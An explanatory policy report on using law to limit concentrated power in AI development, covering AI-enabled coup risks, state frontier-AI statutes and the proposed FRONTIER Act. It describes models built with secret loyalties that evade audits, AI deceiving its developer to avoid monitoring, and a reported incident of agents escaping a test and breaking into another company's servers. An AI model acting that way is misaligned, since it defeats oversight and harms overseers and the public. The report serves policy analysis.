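# How statutory regulation could limit the concentration of power in AI development

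## What it means to limit power in AI development by law

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators call them frontier developers, a term that the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above a set amount of computing power. These companies decide how their models behave, who may use them and how much outsiders learn about them. As governments and businesses hand more work to the models, those decisions affect people who had no part in them, and lawmakers have started to ask what limits should apply to those who make them.

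Concentration of power here means that one person, company or office can act on a large scale and others cannot refuse, correct or remove it. Size alone is not enough, because a company may hold most of a market and still answer to customers who can leave, directors who can dismiss the chief executive and courts that can order it to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, similarly argues that concentration does not establish that disaster will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, uses as its test whether affected people can understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or obtain a review.

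*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the phrase more broadly, to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. That problem is serious, but it mostly calls for other laws, such as those on taxes and transfers.

### Three forms of concentration

The most familiar form of concentrated power is market power over AI and its inputs, which include chips, cloud computing and data. Economies of scale push the market for large models towards a few firms, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that markets are more concentrated further up the chain. The economists Korinek and Vipra treat this first as a competition problem, because the market may tip towards one firm, and then as a political one, because market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

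A few insiders can also control a developer, whatever its share of the market, and much of what they control is hidden from the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Customers, researchers and journalists soon report on a released model, but they can't test an internal one, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. In American nuclear plants, by contrast, federal inspectors work on site. Kwon and Casper also cite a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. As models do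 more of the work, fewer employees are in a position to notice wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it.

People worry most about the use of AI to seize or entrench political power. The person responsible might be a company executive, a president or a general. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes openly seizing control of an institution as one of several routes. A company could also grow so rich that governments depend on it for revenue, and whoever controls the AI systems that people rely on for advice could make it harder for the public to see what is happening.

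Each form of concentration can contribute to the others. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom *Artificial Intelligence* cites, argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it. One form can also occur without the others. For example, a head of state could buy AI systems in a perfectly competitive market and use them to dismantle the courts.

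### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of this danger. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and it states that such systems did not yet exist. The report identifies three risk factors.

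One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. Replacing those people with AI systems trained to obey whoever is in charge removes that check. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey the illegal order.

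The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The authors think a chief executive is the most likely culprit. An executive whose engineers are already obedient AI systems could order them to build the disposition into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, and eventually to systems that an army or a ministry buys. Inspecting a system at the point of purchase may be too late, since the seller could have used its own models extensively to prepare the system to pass. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with a narrow form of secret loyalty, which researchers built that year.

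The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If many groups had superhuman help with strategy or hacking, they could hold one another in check, but a single group with that help could break into military systems, design weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre its opponents in ordinary politics. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because the same group could hide a loyalty that nobody else has the skill to find.

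The authors ask governments to make developers do the following, through legislation, regulation or the terms of public contracts:

- write rules into each model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave, so that it follows the law and refuses to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty;
- let several independent groups test whether the model keeps to those rules;
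- audit models for secret loyalties, examining the training data and code as well as the finished model;
- adopt security that binds senior executives too, for instance by requiring several people to approve access to a model without safeguards;
- share information about what their models can do, internal ones included, and about who is using the company's computing power and for what;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself.

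Other recommendations concern governments' own conduct. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. Armed forces should buy AI from more than one provider, and no single person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup. The legislature should have technical expertise, as should the executive, and governments should not merge AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary.

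The report acknowledges that much remains unsettled. For example, a rule against building secret loyalties would also apply to researchers who build them to learn how to detect them. The report suggests allowing such work by default, then logging it and checking it against the researcher's official duties.

### Rivals outside and checks inside

Forethought distinguishes the concentration of power between AI projects from its concentration within them. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever is ahead and government centralisation could reduce the number of developers. Security restrictions and the automation of research could reduce the number of people within each developer who can use the best models. A law aimed at one of these problems may do nothing about the other.

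Suppose a court divides the leading developer into two equal companies. Customers gain a choice, and neither company can dictate prices. But two chief executives, instead of one, can now demand unrestricted use of their company's strongest internal model or order staff to build a secret loyalty into a model. Neither company has a new duty to tell anyone about such use.

The break-up creates an opportunity because it leaves two sets of models with separate origins. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggested that two companies' systems could audit each other for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's system control a robot and give the other company's system the power to shut it down. Rivals have strong commercial reasons to keep their models closed to each other, so competition alone will not produce this arrangement and somebody has to require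 it.

Strong internal checks can likewise exist without competition. Davidson thought that a single, very carefully designed national project could carry less risk of a coup than the situation in 2025, when very little constrained the companies. He still preferred several regulated projects, because a lone developer would leave outsiders without comparable expertise and so unable to check its models reliably.

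Keeping several developers level may not be possible. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, points out that the leading companies have been within months of each other, but that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A tight race also leaves less time for safety work. She is interested in two legal requirements instead. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly doing otherwise. A third party would need to verify compliance with both. The first requirement is hard to reconcile with Forethought's advice that some military and hacking capabilities should go only to trusted bodies, so a workable version would probably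 need exceptions for the most dangerous models.

### Audits, purpose requirements and structural limits

Legislators have three main tools for these problems. An audit is a check on a developer by an outsider. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make large developers pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules. A purpose requirement is a legal duty to pursue a stated public aim as well as, or ahead of, profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation, for example, must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in the charter. A structural limit restricts what a company may own, control or combine. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal of December 2026 would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes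 Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

Audits and purpose requirements mostly regulate conduct inside a company, while structural limits mostly regulate the number and size of companies in the market. The distinction is not strict. For example, a rule that no executive may have sole control of a model's training would be structural in spirit, but it would not change any company's market share.

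Companies can adopt versions of all three voluntarily, and some have. A statute adds a legal duty, and it can also compel access and impose penalties. A company can usually rewrite or quietly ignore a safety policy it has published voluntarily, but the House bill would require large developers to write, publish and follow one. An invited auditor sees only what the company agrees to show, but the July 2026 version of the bill would give government-licensed verifiers unredacted material from the very largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

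Finally, law adds some permanence. Forethought describes laws as hard to establish but also hard to remove, and company policies as easier to establish and to remove. A legislature can repeal its own statute, and Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power might strip away many safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because most people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up.

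All this depends on which harms the statute covers. Frontier AI laws mostly address catastrophic risk. California's enacted definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the July bill's definition both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion. Neither counts the loss of political control as a harm in itself. A model that quietly favoured its maker's chief executive when advising ministers might never meet the threshold. The audits that such laws require could still uncover this bias, but only if the auditors were looking for it.

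The bills are changing quickly. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress on 4 December 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### Doubts about the threat and the remedy

Many people find an AI-enabled coup too remote to legislate for. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a company attempting one would face considerable obstacles, several of which Davidson listed on AXRP. If the company trained a secret loyalty into a model, someone with a better test might detect it in the stored model years later. Armed forces will run hundreds of specialised systems rather than one chatbot, and they already guard against foreign sabotage. Executives might also hesitate to rely on a deceptive model because it could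 be deceiving them. Davidson, when pressed, put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". Hadshar adds that AI may turn out less powerful than the scenarios assume, or that existing institutions may cope.

Current evidence cannot settle the number. The better argument for acting early is that many of the measures have other uses. An audit for hidden loyalty to a chief executive would also help to catch a model that had acquired hidden aims by accident, and Davidson thinks most such measures are useful against both dangers. The argument is weaker for structural limits, which cost more and are harder to undo.

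Another group of critics thinks the real problem is ordinary monopoly. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* traces the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft to the data, infrastructure and money that let them edge out competitors or buy them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* begins with the traditional concerns of competition law, such as extractive prices and firms that favour their own products, then turns to national security and politics. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. These harms can occur without superhuman AI, and competition law already offers remedies for some of them. Those remedies would do much less to constrain a chief executive with sole control of an internal model, so the antimonopoly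 case is a better reason to supplement audits of developers than to replace them.

Others fear a stronger state more than strong companies. Hadshar accepts that government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier. Davidson observed that a president, unlike a company, would not need secrecy, because he could openly demand loyal systems and claim the legal authority to do so. The July bill largely leaves this danger unaddressed, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Forethought proposes dividing the oversight, so that sensitive information about AI projects reaches legislators from all the major parties, independent auditors and many of the company's own employees, as well as officials who answer to the president.

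## State laws on transparency and whistleblowers in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debates its bills, three states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it into line with California's law. She signed the resulting amendments in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance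 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its most demanding duties, a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit, begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in these states as well as across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports.

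### What developers must publish and report

The laws share most of their wording. Each applies to frontier developers, identified by a threshold of computing power, and puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

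A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and security. California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, and New York's regulator has broad power to make rules, so a vague framework may be less likely to satisfy the law there. None of the laws sets a minimum standard of safety. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

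Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. All developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

Some events require a report to the state. A critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with the same result. It also includes a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They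 differ on other points:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
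| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of major owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the publicity from a lawsuit might well cost it more.

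### How California dropped audits and Illinois adopted them

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safeguards subject to outside audit, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that safety rules were needed but wanted them based on better evidence, so he convened a working group of experts. SB 53 followed from the group's recommendations.

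In July 2025 an Assembly committee added to the bill a yearly outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The audit had been removed by September, and the committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists it among several provisions that the bill's supporters gave up "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

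It is not clear who asked for which change. Technology trade groups opposed the bill or sought amendments, while the developer Anthropic supported it. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the details of the late amendments when asked, and that his office declined to name the people involved.

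In February 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill that proposed a yearly check by an outside auditor, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the first version of the Safety Measures Act a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* then replaced that existing bill's contents with the act. Edly-Allen said the purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

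Under the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Because the audit checks compliance, a company with a weak framework could pass. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may know things about the company that its regulator does not.

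A Virginia bill originally created a licence for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether AI systems meet safety standards (Virginia Public Access Project, *SB384*, 2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 instead directs a legislative commission to evaluate the idea. The text on the Virginia Legislative Information System gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report and, if it favoured a framework for IVOs, required it to cover the feasibility of licensing them. Fathom (2026), an organisation that supports IVOs, reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, so the study at least had support from both parties.

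### What the laws reveal about power inside a company

The state laws partly address internal deployment. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. California lets a company set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.

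The summaries are confidential and cover only what the company chose to assess. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish the assessments themselves. No provision requires a summary to state who can use a model without safeguards or for what purpose, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors who could check.

A framework must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. If a company writes that a safety committee approves every release, a chief executive who ignores the committee puts the company in breach. But the company does not have to create such a committee, and could accurately disclose that the chief executive makes every final decision. The Illinois audit should help from 2028, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

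The security rules come closest to addressing secret loyalties. A framework must explain how the company protects unreleased models from "unauthorized modification" by insiders as well as outsiders. This plainly covers a rogue engineer who tampers with a model, but it is much less clear that it covers a chief executive who orders the same change, since the company may treat that order as authorisation.

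New York and Illinois also require large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one must list only those with 50% or more. A publicly traded company would not have to name a founder who effectively controlled it with 30% of its shares. Each state's regulator can ask for further information on the disclosure form, and could close this gap by asking about voting control.

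None of the three laws lists illegitimate concentration of power as a risk. Under their shared definition of catastrophic risk, a model must contribute to mass casualties or huge damage by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A power grab could easily involve none of these. An executive who closely directs a model's cyberattack on a ministry provides human oversight, and a model that is secretly loyal to that executive may be under very tight control. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

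Politicians in California and Illinois mentioned the risk of concentrated power, but the definitions in the statutes do not reflect their remarks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that those who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent". When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability, the Daily Herald reported.

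### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who could notice an abuse of power inside a developer. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects a disclosure to any of these recipients:

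- the state Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee proves that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can intervene before the case ends, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and report on it to their officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a complaint with an officer accused in it, even if that officer is the chief executive.

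Critics think California's statute protects too few people. The San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments had removed protection for contractors, board members and thousands of low- and mid-level staff, and quoted early supporters of the bill who regretted the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, defended a narrower scope, saying that companies had legitimate trade secrets and feared unfair accusations. Under the statute, a reasonable belief about a future catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act, is enough for protection. This is broader than the newspaper's description, which was that employees have protection mostly after harm has occurred. Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

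The serious gap in whistleblower protection concerns dangers that are neither catastrophic nor illegal. The Institute for Law & AI supports a proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly because it would protect people who report substantial dangers to public safety, even if their employer had broken no law.

Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Employees in New York rely on an existing state law, which protects reports of what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section and added its own emergency agency to the list of those who can receive reports. However, it left out California's special rules on lawsuits, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. Employees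 in Illinois can still use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much it can matter who receives a disclosure. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

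OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believed OpenAI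 had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they made their case in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

The ABC News report mentions no whistleblower statute, and the public facts do not settle whether one applied. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to certain recipients, such as the Attorney General. METR is a private organisation and is not on that list, so an employee would not gain this protection by telling METR about a danger, even if the developer had invited it in. Posting a letter publicly does not qualify either. Writing to an internal safety committee might qualify if its members had authority over the employee or were covered employees with power to investigate,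 but these researchers published their letter after losing their jobs.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have partly closed this gap. It barred developers from stopping outside assessors of catastrophic risk from taking information to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This would have protected an assessor who reported to the state, but not an employee who confided in the assessor.

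Protection also depends on what the employee reports. A researcher in California might discover that an executive has ordered staff to build a secret loyalty into a model. SB 53 would protect her report to the Attorney General if she reasonably believed that the order broke the company's published framework. If the framework did not address secret loyalties, she would need to point to another violation of the law, or to a danger of catastrophe as the statute defines it. A researcher who is unsure whether the law protects her may keep quiet.

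### Enforcement so far and the value of disclosure

There is little enforcement to judge, since only California's law is in force. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated that law, SB 53, when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI said that the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, lacked the kind of autonomy that would have triggered additional safeguards under the company's own framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the company was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Neither report describes a case brought by the Attorney General, who alone can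 seek the penalty. The first official figures on safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027.

The episode supports a common objection to transparency laws, that disclosure alone changes little. A company writes the rules it must follow and has some incentive to write them loosely. If a rule becomes inconvenient, the company can change it and publish an explanation. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

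The reply is that other checks depend on disclosure. The watchdog could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public, and an employee who reports a breach needs a written commitment to point to. The best evidence for this view comes from Illinois, where legislators copied California's disclosure duties almost word for word and then added an auditor to check them. That would have been much harder without a published framework to audit. The argument is persuasive for the dangers that a framework must address. It is weaker for abuses of power, because an auditor who checks a company against a framework that never mentions secret loyalties has no duty to look for them.

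## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028 to test whether a company has followed its own safety rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a second outside check on whether those rules are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its number is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

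The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November, and rival drafts have appeared in both chambers. None has become law. The July text covers the whole scheme, from the first published document to a government order to shut down a model.

### Three tiers of developer

The lowest tier covers every frontier developer. The July text sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, counting both training and the developer's later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Revenue and spending are totalled over the previous 36 months and include the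 company's affiliates. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each trained a model above the computing threshold. Under the bill, a company must meet both a spending and a revenue requirement to enter a higher tier. Cedar qualifies as very large. Birch qualifies as large because it meets both requirements for that tier and neither for the next. Alder has spent three times what the large tier requires, but its revenue is about $10 million too low, so it stays in the lowest tier.

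| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $40 million | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $3 billion | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Report on each newly deployed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject to emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
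| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration and disclosure of owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | No | No | Yes |

Yet a company like Alder may be the one to worry about. It is funded by investors, sells little and could keep its best model for its own staff. A developer must report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so Alder could use a powerful system internally for years without publishing anything about it. It would still have to report a theft of the model or a loss of control. The government could also order it to stop, but someone would first have to notice the danger and tell the government.

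A revenue test makes sense if the main danger comes from customers, since a company with few sales has few customers, but much less sense if the danger arises inside the company. The test also does little to protect small businesses here, because no small business spends $1 billion on AI. Without the revenue test, the large tier would cover Alder.

If Alder belonged to a rich parent company, the parent's revenue might count too. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would leave out a laboratory that the parent owned directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could matter a good deal to a company near the revenue threshold.

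### From the published framework to the shutdown order

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework within a year of the act's passage, or within 90 days of reaching the tier if that is later. Much of the required content, including how the company decides whether to use a model internally, matches what the state laws require. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A vague framework that satisfies California's law might therefore not meet the federal requirements.

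The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and the company's reason for it. It's unclear how much of the report the government would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

Developers of every size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. The federal definition is usefully broader than the states' because it counts any unauthorised access or change to a model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Members of the public could report incidents through the same confidential channel.

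State attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports could sue for the bill's daily fines alongside the federal Attorney General. Cedar's revenue averages about $27 million a day, so a single continuing violation, at up to $1 million a day, could cost it nearly 4% of revenue, which is enough to make most companies file the required paperwork.

Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence. The IVO judges whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $10 billion. If it will probably bring $50 billion in benefits, it passes on a simple reading.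 The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to value lives in dollars, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

The IVO reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit the findings first. The company then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report again within a week.

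The July text does not directly require the company to carry out the corrections. Cedar could reply on time that it intends to do very little, receive an unfavourable opinion, publish a redacted version and still avoid a fine. The Under Secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Otherwise, the pressure on the company comes from publicity until the danger is imminent. The IVO must then alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

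The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order can take effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, so a developer can't evade the order by training a copy. Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully breaks one, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison. This is the bill's only criminal penalty, and it could apply to a chief executive.

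### How a verifier gains and loses its licence

An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out how the organisation will judge developers, how it will prescribe corrections and check them, how it will keep up with new technology, and what qualifications its staff have. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

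The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence;
- models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its other obligations under the act.

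An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make, so it has a strong reason to put the problems it finds in writing.

The threat of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent to careless auditing, because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead the government but sets no fine of its own for doing so. Without immunity, few organisations would risk assessing a technology that could kill thousands of people, but the protection leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its business. The developer also chooses and pays the IVO, an arrangement that has caused problems in financial auditing.

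The idea of licensed private regulators comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In the 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. Governments would regulate these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways to reach those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark thought that public agencies lacked the money, skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI.

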